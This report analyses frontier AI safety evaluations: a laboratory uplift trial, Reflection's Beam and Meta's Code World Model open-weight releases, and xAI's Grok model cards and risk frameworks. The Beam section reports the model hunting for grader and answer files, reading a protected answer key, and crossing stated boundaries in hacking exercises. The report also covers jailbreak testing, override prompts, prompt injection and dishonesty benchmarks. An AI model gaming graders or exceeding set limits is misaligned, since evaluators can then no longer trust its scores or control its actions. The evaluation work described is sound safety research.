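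Poor use of the models may explain part of the gap too. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a model that can read images could have examined a photograph of a failed experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who had their help, so the novices were evidently not using all of the models' ability. However, heavier users in the laboratory did no better at growing cells than lighter ones, so merely asking more questions apparently didn't help, though more practice might.

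Most leading models now score so well on written tests that developers can't use the results to rule out danger. Developers also can't tell from a high score whether a beginner using the model would succeed in a laboratory.

### What even a larger trial would leave uncertain

More participants would fix the problem of statistical power but not several others. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and identified nine recurring methodological problems.

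Some design choices limit how far a result applies. Any study has to pick one route to harm, and finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Researchers also can't recruit the people they are worried about, so students stand in for attackers who may be more motivated, better funded or more patient. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but their participants, unlike a real attacker, could not take work home or ask anyone for help.

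Other problems make the two groups harder to compare. Members of a control group can cheat far more easily with a chatbot than with an experimental drug. In the trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Participants also know whether they have a model, so their expectations can affect how they work. The models can also change during a trial. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a model that began refusing more requests after an unannounced update. In the laboratory trial, the changes were at least known, with GPT-5 becoming available in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

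The interviewees expected that three of the 16 studies they discussed would never be published, for commercial or security reasons. One expert complained that system cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they sat an exam or planned a project. A developer that commissions a trial could settle these points in the contract. It could also start from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which proposes 33 guidelines.

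### The models are now old

The trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, which are several generations behind those on sale in late 2026. Newer models score higher on SecureBio's virology test, but nobody knows how much more they would help someone working in a laboratory. People have also had more than a year to get better at using AI, and newer tools built for biologists may make fewer of the errors that spoiled the DNA task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

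No comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest evidence is a planning exercise with 33 participants, described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on average with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference, although the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. The exercise tested experts writing plans, so it can't update the finding about novices doing laboratory work. It does suggest that experts may gain more from models than novices do, but no published trial seems to have tested experts in a laboratory.

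### Who could run one before a release

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, or about $12,400 per participant. It also took four people's full attention for over a year. LAB-Bench, a well-known set of written biology questions, cost more, at an estimated $2.9 million, but a developer can reuse a question set on its next model and would have to recruit new people for another trial.

The team also needed a good deal of outside help:

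- An ethics board approved the protocol, and a separate committee oversaw biological safety.
- Advisers in virology, biosecurity and national security reviewed the design and authorised publication.
- An independent statistician assigned the groups, and three outside adjudicators decided who had attended enough to count in the secondary analysis.
- The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for it, and staff at six large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, helped with design and operations.

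The companies' involvement is a reason for some caution, because their association, the Forum, had a seat on the advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the team published its analysis code.

A trial large enough to detect a doubling from 6 per cent would need 350 people in each group and, on the same schedule, about 109,000 hours of bench time, compared with about 24,000 in 2025. Running longer trials or making the tasks slightly easier would increase statistical power with fewer resources. So would using progress through the steps as the main outcome, because every participant would then contribute information, not only the few who finish.

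No developer could fit a trial like this between finishing a model and launching it. METR puts that interval at days or a few weeks, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. No release decision depended on the result, and no developer had committed in advance to act on a bad one. The six companies that helped could easily afford to commission such trials, but they would have to start long before they had a model to test, or hold a finished model back for months.

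METR proposes running trials about every six months, covering several models at once, and using the results to check the quick tests that developers run before each launch. Companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. A small developer with no biologists could contribute to a joint fund on much the same terms as a large one. A dedicated in-house safety team matters less here than one might expect, because METR considers people who can organise a laboratory study the scarcest resource, and Active Site managed this one with a team of four.

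Releasing a model before the trial results are in depends on being able to correct a mistake. If the trial shows that the model gives beginners real help, a developer that runs it on its own servers can tighten any filters it has already built. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot do this, so it would need the results before release.

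## Reflection's Beam and Meta's Code World Model

Reflection AI, a new company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters and specialises in coding, reasoning and using software tools. Meta, a large company that already had a published safety framework, developed Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes and reasons about computer code. Both developers tested their models for hazardous knowledge, concluded that a release would add little risk, and put the weights online. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the testing of Beam at length, while Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is shorter and states its omissions more openly.

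### What changes when anyone can download the model

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a developer cannot recall or monitor a downloaded model, and that users can train away its refusals. Meta's own reference list includes a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing the safety training from Llama 3, an earlier Meta model, "in minutes". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

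A developer planning an open release therefore has good reason to test a version with the refusals trained out, and ideally one with extra training in the hazardous field too. Neither company reported doing so. Meta said it had left out "malicious fine-tuning" because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It intends to explore such tests in future. Reflection tested compressed copies of Beam and tried ten hostile instructions such as "Ignore your safety training", but neither step removes what the model learned in safety training.

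Meta's assumption is weak because only one person needs the expertise to alter the model. That person can post the altered copy, and others only need to know how to download it.

Testing an altered model is feasible. According to Zhang, OpenAI tested how well its open-weight gpt-oss models resisted tampering before releasing them in August 2025. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological risk.

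### Beam's biology results

Reflection ran Beam and 12 other open-weight models through the SecureBio tests used on GPT-5.5 in April, in some cases using newer editions. It ran each test three times on each model.

| Test | Beam's score | Rank of 13 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), 100 questions | 61% | 1st | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 107 text-only questions | 52% | joint 3rd | 21.1% |
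| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), 200 questions | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| World Class Bio, 96 questions | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
| Designing DNA fragments, 10 targets | 82.1% | 11th | none given |
| Evading DNA screening, 10 targets | 27.9% | 11th | none given |

Beam ranked first on HPCT by a small margin, getting 183 of 300 answers right over three runs, while the models tied for third got 180. It is more worrying that the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3 per cent, far above the expert reference.

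Beam's 52 per cent on VCT is not comparable with GPT-5.5's matching score because the two models answered different sets of questions. GPT-5.5 answered 322, some with images. Beam answered only the text questions from a later edition, after Reflection left out the 172 that needed images. World Class Bio allows a better comparison because both models answered 96 questions. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent and Beam scored 37.9 per cent. The marking may still have differed. Reflection used a jury of three AI models, all of which were among the 13 models it was ranking.

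Beam made 30 attempts at the DNA design task. Reflection excluded two that reached the two-and-a-half-hour time limit after Beam repeatedly called its tools incorrectly. Beam passed 23 of the remaining 28, or 82.1 per cent. Counting the two excluded attempts as failures lowers the score to 23 out of 30, or 76.7 per cent, which is a better estimate of what a user would get from a single try. Beam also solved all ten targets at least once in three tries. That result matters more for judging danger, because a person who has downloaded the model can try as often as they like.

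Refusals probably lowered these scores only slightly. Beam refused 4.9 per cent of the World Class Bio questions and one DNA design attempt. On the three multiple-choice tests, Reflection marked refusals as wrong without counting them, so readers cannot check how much they affected those scores.

### A model that looks for the grader

Reflection AI reviewed the records of the DNA tasks and found that Beam had searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics, tests or expected answers. Another open model, Inkling 1T, did much the same, and neither found anything that helped.

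A successful search would have inflated the score. This is a realistic worry, since the variable name "single_true" gave GPT-6 Astra part of the answer in one of OpenAI's tests. But a model that tries to satisfy an imagined grader can also score too low. In the screening task, Beam often assumed that the evaluator would check whether its fragments passed the screen but would not try to reconstruct the original sequence. It therefore submitted plans that merely looked plausible, and the jury gave them little or no credit. Beam averaged 27.9 per cent, which put it eleventh of the 13. If only the best of three attempts at each target counts, it averaged 51.6 per cent and came fifth. Its low score is partly the result of a bad guess about the marking, so it would be unwise to read it as a limit on what Beam can do.

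Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models' security, found related behavior when it gave Beam hacking exercises with a stated boundary. Beam crossed the boundary in four of the five runs where it could not finish the job otherwise, and in none of the five where it could. In a simulated audit, Beam also read a protected answer key, although it had already worked out its answers and did not change them.

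A tester can reduce the problem by preventing the model from accessing the marking files, but only the transcripts show whether the model solved the task, found the answer, or tried to satisfy a grader that did not exist.

### Chemistry, hacking and twenty novices

Reflection itself tested Beam's chemical knowledge with the chemistry part of WMDP, the four-option benchmark. Beam scored 62.4 per cent, near the bottom of a range from 58.6 to 78.2. The test software took the option to which Beam assigned the highest probability, A, B, C or D, instead of asking it to write an answer. This method is useful because a model can't refuse, but the model also can't reason before answering, so the score may understate what Beam knows.

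To test Beam's cyber capability, Reflection used 50 "capture-the-flag" challenges from Irregular, a security-testing company. In each, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones, and the second-highest number of hard ones, but not the single expert challenge. Its five failures on easy challenges are odd, because most of the other models solved nearly all of them and Beam beat almost every model on the hard ones. It may have had trouble with its tools. Reflection acknowledged that it had not tuned its agent software for security work and that better software could raise the score materially.

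Irregular also ran its own private tests, in which Beam's average success rate ranged from 43 to 60 per cent across categories of individual tasks, but it completed none of the longer scenarios. Irregular judged that the model "in its tested form" did not materially alter the threat. That qualification is important because anyone can retrain the model.

In a small trial with people, twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, drew up the marking scheme with experts in the field. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

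Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the trial can't support this. It had no internet-only group, so it could compare Beam with Kimi but could not measure uplift from either. It was also small. The Cambridge laboratory trial could not reliably detect a doubling with about 77 people in each group, and this one had ten. One participant with no scientific education scored 56 in five hours, which is another reason to run a larger trial.

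Even the comparison with Kimi is hard to interpret, because Beam refuses more often. In Reflection's own refusal test, Beam refused 83.3 per cent of harmful requests about biological weapons and Kimi K3 refused 63.0 per cent. A lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for the gap in that comparison, since Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi on both HPCT and VCT. If refusals explain the gap, anyone who trained Beam not to refuse could close it. Giving ten more people a version of Beam altered in this way would have helped to show whether they do.

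### How well the refusals held

Reflection put a lot of effort into refusals. On BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, Beam refused 64.6 per cent of the high-risk prompts, second among the 13 models, and answered 97.2 per cent of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts. Two contractors, Handshake and Mercor, spent 1,500 hours trying to get Beam and its precursors to break the rules, and Reflection used failures from the earlier rounds for training.

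Gray Swan tested the refusals with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. In biology and chemistry, individual attempts rarely worked, and Shade got past the refusals in fewer than half of the scenarios. In the other fields, including cyber, it eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Shade attacked only through conversation, with the safety training intact.

Such refusals will deter a casual user, who may never look for an altered copy, but they offer much less protection against a determined one. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data is harder to undo, as O'Brien and colleagues found with small models. Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and said it kept operational hacking material out of the training data. It described filters for individual harms as future work, so Beam apparently learned its virology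 from text that nobody had filtered for biological risk.

### Code World Model's automated assessment

Meta compared Code World Model with three open-weight models: Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and its own Llama 4 Maverick. The report is dated May 2026, but its references were accessed in September 2025, so the tests are probably older than the report's date implies.

The assessment was automated, with question sets and agent tasks but no human participants. In biology, Code World Model was close to the expert reference and well below the strongest comparison model, gpt-oss-120b:

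| Test | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 31.2% | 48.1% | 31% |
| VCT, text-only | 23.8% | 40.7% | 22% |
| MBCT | 32.7% | 47.4% | 33% |

Meta also developed two private sets of biology questions with Frontier Design Group and outside experts, using less harmful organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Code World Model scored lowest on both. In cyber tests, it solved 10 of 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, one fewer than the best of the four models tested, and 1 of 12 private ones. None of the four took over any of the ten practice machines.

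Meta's elicitation was reasonable within its limits. It gave each model ten attempts at every cyber challenge and counted one success as a pass, reasoning that real attackers can also retry. For biology, it tried six variants of the standing instructions but used none, because the model appeared to perform best without them. Code World Model refused almost nothing in the written tests, so refusals did not hide its knowledge there.

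Besides fine-tuning, Meta's tests left out images, very long documents, richer hacking tools and realistic corporate networks. The report includes no uplift trial, no test of whether the model declines harmful requests, and no chemistry test beyond WMDP. These gaps would be serious for a stronger model. But somebody able to fine-tune Code World Model for harm could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b instead and start with a much more capable model, so Meta's decision looks sound. Meta placed the model within the "moderate" risk level of its framework.

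### If every release is judged against the last

Both companies relied on marginal risk. Under Reflection's policy, the Open Safety Framework, a model gets a "Limited" rating if it does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". Beam received this rating for biological, chemical and cyber weapons and for loss of human control.

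For biology, Reflection argued that Beam's abilities fell within the range of existing open models. It said that the novice trial and the outside testing showed no gain in the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harm over a comparable model. It also cited the practical barriers to making a weapon and the wide availability of similar models. Reflection therefore counted availability twice, as the standard of comparison and as a reason for reassurance. The report gives no score that would have led to a different rating.

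The trouble is that the accepted standard of comparison has already risen a long way, and no developer had to decide to raise it. The best comparison model in Meta's report scored 48.1 per cent on HPCT. In Reflection's report, the lowest of the 13 scores was 48.3 per cent, although on a later edition of the test. Beam's 61 per cent would have been about 13 points above the best of Meta's three comparison models, but by November 2026 four other open models were within a point of it. The expert reference stayed at 31 per cent throughout.

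A strict rule against exceeding existing models would not cause this by itself. One cause is the word "material", which leaves room for the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described. Beam's HPCT score, for example, was only 0.3 points above the next best. Another is that a single incautious developer can raise the baseline for everyone. Özcan and colleagues observed that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. They also noted that Meta had released its most advanced open models, evidently the Llama 4 series, without a public assessment against its own framework. A Llama 4 model then became part of the baseline for Code World Model. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b was first a model that might add biological risk, and then Meta and Reflection both used it for comparison.

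Defenders of marginal risk argue, with good reason, that withholding one more model prevents very little harm if a dozen comparable ones are already available. An attacker would download GLM-5.2 instead, which beat Beam on virology. Withholding Beam would hurt Reflection and deprive the public of a model that refuses more harmful requests than most of its rivals.

This is largely right about a single release, provided that the models are equivalent. Reflection's tests leave some doubt about that. Nobody compared the models after fine-tuning, and a serious attacker would use fine-tuned versions. Reflection also advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. The lower cost would make Beam more accessible, and the biology rating does not cover cost.

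The reply also doesn't address the total risk. A forum post written soon after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, considered open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if none existed, mostly through a small chance of a severe pandemic. The author still thought the benefits, chiefly for research on controlling more powerful AI, probably outweighed this, but declined to campaign for such releases. The figure is speculative, and nobody has shown that Beam belongs in this category. But if 13 equivalent models did create a risk of that size, each developer could truthfully report that its own model had added almost nothing to it.

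Developers could keep the marginal comparison and add one against a fixed reference, such as the expert score or the best open model on a stated date, and set a limit on the total rise they would accept. Choosing the reference would be contentious, and Zhang notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish. The issue extends beyond open weights, since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* also has a section on marginal risk.

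### Who did the work and who decided

Meta's assessment came from a dedicated Preparedness Team and an AI Security Team. The report lists 24 people and groups the core contributors by field, with five on cybersecurity and four on chemistry and biology. The teams ran the tests themselves, using public benchmarks, SecureBio's questions and Meta's own.

Reflection's staffing is less clear. Its report lists more than 200 contributors alphabetically, without their roles. A "Safety Team" reviewed transcripts from automated attacks, but its size and place in the company are unclear. Reflection ran most of the tests itself and bought much of the expertise. SecureBio had written the biology tests, Irregular supplied the hacking challenges, Nemesys Insights built the marking scheme for the novice trial, and Gray Swan ran its own attacks. A new company can evidently assemble a broad set of tests this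 way, though Reflection did not buy a test of an altered model.

Neither report names the person or body that approved the release. Meta wrote only "We therefore release it as an open-weight model". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that decision-making authority in Meta's framework "remains unclear", and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* now divides governance of advanced models into three stages. Neither report describes a test result that delayed or restricted a release. Reflection retrained Beam when attackers found weaknesses in its refusals, but the report mentions no consequence of Beam's first place on a test about dangerous pathogens.

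Each of Reflection's training runs had a designated owner who checked that it was ready to start, and two people were on call at all times during the run. The report mentions no equivalent owner for the decision to publish the weights. Reflection is already training a larger open-weight model and says it has begun early work on laboratory trials for more capable models. Those trials can affect the larger model's release only if someone has the authority to hold back the weights until the results arrive.

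## xAI: safety as everyone's job

Elon Musk founded xAI, which develops the Grok models, in 2023. In February 2026 he rejected having a dedicated safety team, writing on X that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissing such a team as a "fake department with no power" that exists to reassure outsiders. He cited two of his other companies, saying that Tesla has no safety team and makes the safest car, and that SpaceX has no safety team either. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news page, carried a milder version of the claim, in which neither company has a massive, independent safety department.

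Musk was responding to criticism from former employees. In The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, one said that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". Futurism's *Safety Last* repeated another quotation from the same reporting, that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, but attributed some of the departures to a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, counted at least 11 engineers and two co-founders who announced their departures that week.

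The articles all draw on what two unnamed former employees told The Verge, so they amount to less evidence than their number suggests. xAI's own documents are a better guide to how it tests its models.

Musk is right that a safety department without power achieves little. But a company without a safety department still needs someone who can stop a release.

### Grok 4's late model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety testing. Fortune (2025) pointed out that at a summit in Seoul the year before, xAI had signed commitments to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. The company did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed.

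xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, about six weeks after the release. The company had removed the model's safeguards and run four sets of tests: the virology test VCT, the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP, BioLP-Bench, in which a model looks for the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and CyBench, a collection of 40 hacking challenges. Outside researchers had written all four, so xAI could run them without employing a virologist.

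Grok 4 answered 60 per cent of VCT's text questions correctly through xAI's developer interface and 71 per cent in the web version, compared with 22.1 per cent for human experts. It also beat the experts at finding mistakes in protocols. xAI described its "expert-level biology capabilities" as the area of highest concern and put filters on all its products to block help with critical steps towards biological and chemical weapons. For cyberattacks, it relied on trained refusals and instructions to the model, because unnamed outside testers had found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack.

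Adding filters was a sensible response to a bad result, but customers already had the model when the result became public. The card gives no date for the filters, so readers can't tell whether they were running in July.

xAI has used much the same tests since. The last column of this table covers MASK, a test of honesty that became important within a week.

| Model | Date of card | VCT | WMDP biology | CyBench | Dishonesty on MASK |
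|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 Aug 2025 | 60% | 87% | 43% | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 Aug 2025 | 28.7% | 72.0% | 22.5% | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 Sep 2025 | 54.5% | 85.2% | 30.0% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 Nov 2025 | 61% | 87% | 39% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 Apr 2026 | 54% | 91% | 53% | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 Jul 2026 | 65.5% | 90.9% | not reported | 0.67% (new marking) |
| Human reference | | 22.1% | 61% | none given | none given |

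These are all question sets or computer exercises. None of the six cards reports a trial in which people attempted a task with the model's help.

### A release limit and the model that missed it

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on the same day as the Grok 4 card, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a biology and chemistry set that xAI developed with SecureBio, and its dishonesty rate on MASK must be below 1 in 2. MASK compares a model's answers when it has a reason to lie with its answers when asked neutrally.

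Both conditions concern how a model tends to behave. Neither is a capability threshold, so a model could score 100 per cent on VCT without triggering anything in the framework. xAI promised to add further thresholds.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model, which the company released anyway. It did not consider the result a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But xAI also wrote in the card that people could use it as a general-purpose chat model, and said it had therefore run most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

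The Information reported that the coding model's release had violated xAI's new policy. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch and had spotted the violation, accused the company of "trying to do so quietly". xAI most likely broke the policy's limit on dishonesty.

In xAI's defence, it published the 71.9 in its own card, and its framework allows the expected benefits of a release to outweigh the risk that a benchmark identifies. However, the card mentions neither the limit nor the exception, and doesn't identify who decided to apply the exception. The score also measures dishonesty under pressure rather than hazardous knowledge. On the biology and hacking tests, Grok Code Fast 1 was much weaker than Grok 4, and xAI reasonably concluded that it added little risk there. Still, this is the clearest public example of an xAI model missing a condition for release, and xAI released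 it.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent when the model reasoned before answering and 63 per cent when it didn't. Adding a few sentences telling the model to be truthful cut these rates to 21 and 54 per cent. xAI left those sentences out of the standing instructions it released with the model and recommended that developers add their own if their application was sensitive to truthfulness.

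Grok 4.1's rate was just under the limit in November, at 49 per cent with reasoning and 46 per cent without. In July 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a rate of 0.67 per cent under a new marking scheme, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The new scheme may well be fairer. xAI also described the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", although its latest published framework still required a rate below 50 per cent for release.

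### What the filters missed

Readers have had more trouble checking the condition on biology and chemistry, because the first three cards reported refusals of harmful requests in general and gave no separate figure for the restricted questions.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) was the first to report how often the filter failed. It missed 3 per cent of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and none of those about chemistry. When testers added prompt injection, which is text designed to override a system's instructions, it missed 20 per cent in biology and 12 per cent in chemistry. A request that gets past the filter still has to get past the model's own refusals, so these figures are not the rate at which Grok 4.1 gave an answer. The framework leaves open whether the 1-in-20 limit applies to requests disguised in this way, which are the ones a determined attacker would send.

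The results for Grok 4.5 are easier to compare with the limit. With all its safeguards on, it refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous biology requests and 96.7 per cent of dangerous chemistry requests. These rates are within the limit if the questions are similar to those in the framework.

### Risk owners without names

xAI's framework of August 2025 also mentioned "risk owners", people with responsibility for reducing particular risks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced it on 30 December, gave these owners the further jobs of auditing whether the company follows the framework and watching for serious incidents. The new version was written to comply with a Californian law. It kept both numerical limits and repeated the promise to add more.

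Neither framework identifies the owners by name or job title, lists which risk each one is responsible for, or gives them the authority to delay a release. xAI wrote only that it would "balance various factors" in making that decision. The December version added that reviews before release include benchmark results and how well the safeguards work. xAI also wrote that "we" might shut down a running system if it threatened to cause a catastrophe.

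A named owner matters more when a company has no safety team. Suppose safety is everyone's job at the crop-circle developer. An engineer runs the fifty questions, gets the worrying score of 39 and posts it in a chat with two hundred colleagues. Several of them react to the message, but everyone assumes someone else is dealing with it, and the company releases the model. The company could prevent this without hiring anyone by putting in writing that one particular engineer owns the crop-circle risk and must sign off before launch.

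Magic's policy comes closer to this because it puts the company's engineering team in charge of the tests. xAI could add a couple of sentences to its frameworks that also put a specific team in charge.

### The people who did the work

Musk's description doesn't fit xAI's history very well, because the company did have a safety team. Norman Mu, who led it, wrote in a farewell post in February 2026 that the team had worked on xAI's first risk framework, model cards and rounds of safety training. The head of product safety left at about the same time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety efforts, also left around then.

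Some evidence suggests that xAI continued safety work in some form. It kept publishing model cards and has advertised for safety staff. In its December framework, it also credits SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and others with helping to identify the critical steps that its filters cover. One of the job advertisements, *Manager, Safety Operations* in Bastrop, Texas, is weak evidence because the title could refer to content moderation or workplace safety.

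The team's record partly supports Musk's argument. It helped write a limit on dishonesty, and six days later the company released a model that exceeded it. A department that can't enforce its own rule is close to what he was complaining about. He could have fixed this by giving the team authority over releases.

The team also did useful work in correcting its refusal test. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI discovered that the test, which was supposed to cover six languages, had been running only the English prompts. Earlier cards had reported that models answered almost none of the harmful requests. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7 per cent with reasoning and 5 per cent without. xAI disclosed the error and warned readers not to compare the new figures with the old ones.

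Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported in June that the engineer Devin Kim is suing xAI in a California state court. He alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was failing to prioritise safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on the subject.

These are one side's allegations. If they are true, the framework's promise to protect employees who reported breaches anonymously did little for an employee who complained directly to his supervisors.

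### The cards after the departures

xAI continued testing after the team's leaders left. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes capability tests run before safeguards were added and reports that unnamed outside testers received an early version of the model. But the card contains mistakes that a careful reader at the company should have caught.

xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 performed worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a set of questions about genetic cloning. Its own results show the model on 67 per cent and the humans on 60. The same sentence appears in the Grok 4.1 card, where it was true, because that model had scored 46. Somebody apparently copied the text and changed the model's name. The mistake understates Grok 4.20's ability in a skill that xAI itself lists as relevant to bioweapons.

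The new card also repeats the old card's sentence saying that the filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge, but this time it includes no filter results to support it. It lists Grok 4's VCT score as 55 per cent, down from 60 per cent in the 2025 cards, without explaining the change. The most likely reason is that xAI had started to include the questions with images.

Some safety results had also become much worse. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks using software tools, the failure rate rose from 14 per cent for Grok 4.1 with reasoning to 30 per cent for Grok 4.20. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, it rose from 5 to 33 per cent. xAI did not print the earlier figures beside the new ones, and it concluded that with safeguards Grok 4.20 did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models.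 Elsewhere in the card, it acknowledged that the model had become more vulnerable to standing instructions that encourage misuse.

The Grok 4.5 card, from July, reports that the model scored 65.5 per cent on VCT. xAI called this "solid but sub-threshold dual-use knowledge" that would give limited help to somebody already trained, but the card doesn't state the threshold, and xAI's frameworks contain none for VCT. The score is nearly three times the experts' average. It is also higher than the one SecureBio recorded for GPT-6 Astra two months later, although different testers can get different results from the same questions. It is hard to think of a sensible threshold for this test above 65.5 per cent.

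xAI also published two versions of the card. In the 14 July version, it said the WMDP scores came from the model with its safeguards in place. In the 20 July revision, it said the biology and chemistry tests ran without safeguards unless otherwise stated, but the WMDP scores were identical. Either one description is wrong, or xAI ran the test both ways and got the same result to one decimal place. Safeguards may make little difference on a multiple-choice test that models rarely refuse, but readers need to know whether they were in place, and the revision doesn't list its changes.

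xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) improved on this. It appeared on 12 August, and a revision five days later came with a changelog listing corrected results for an internal hacking test, for MASK and for two others. The contents also list additional biology and cyber tests. So the company has kept testing, and in some respects it now tests more than it did in 2025.

The recurring errors suggest that xAI needs someone with the time to check each model card against its own tables before publication, a fairly modest job that an engineer could do. They don't show that losing the safety team caused the errors, since the English-only mistake dates from when the team was there.

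### Tesla and SpaceX

One weakness in the comparison with cars and rockets is that Tesla and SpaceX both employ people whose main job is to find out how the product could hurt someone, even if neither has a department called "safety" that covers everything. SpaceX has had a vice-president for build and flight reliability, a post held by Hans Koenigsmann and then by Bill Gerstenmaier, a former head of human spaceflight at NASA. Tesla has its own crash-test laboratory and engineers who specialise in protecting the people inside the car.

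Both companies also answer to outsiders who can impose consequences. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates defects and can order recalls. In December 2023, after an agency investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks that keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. Tesla has also long cited the agency's crash test results as proof that its cars are safe, so Musk's evidence that Tesla can do without a safety department comes partly from the work of a government safety agency.

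No agency had to approve Grok 4 before xAI released it, and no customer could demand the level of access that NASA had at SpaceX. SpaceX, by contrast, needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch. When a Falcon 9 upper stage failed in July 2024, the agency required an investigation, and the rocket did not fly again for about two weeks. NASA, as a customer, spent years reviewing the Crew Dragon capsule before certifying it for regular flights with astronauts.

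The products also fail in different ways. If a rocket explodes, SpaceX loses the rocket and its engineers start looking for the cause that afternoon. If Grok explains a laboratory technique to someone who intends to misuse it, xAI may never find out, and any harm could come years later to people outside the company. SpaceX engineers get constant, expensive feedback about whether their safety work is succeeding, but xAI engineers mostly get test scores, so it matters a great deal who designs the tests and who has to act on the results.

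One version of Musk's argument still holds. In good engineering organisations, the people who design a part take responsibility for its safety, and a separate safety department can encourage them to stop thinking about it. An AI developer could adopt this culture and still have reliability specialists and an outside regulator, as Tesla and SpaceX do.

### Letting rivals review the models

In July 2026 Musk proposed a different kind of outside check, in which rival AI companies would review each other's models. The idea is promising because rivals already have the computing power and the staff who know how to draw out a model's full ability. They also have a strong motive to find faults, which a contractor hoping for repeat business may lack. A small developer with no biologists could have its model reviewed by a company that employs several.

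The same motive creates the main conflict of interest, because a reviewer that can delay a competitor's launch has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. If two companies review each other regularly, they may instead become lenient, and their reviews would look to outsiders like a good safety record. Each company would also learn a good deal about the other's unreleased products.

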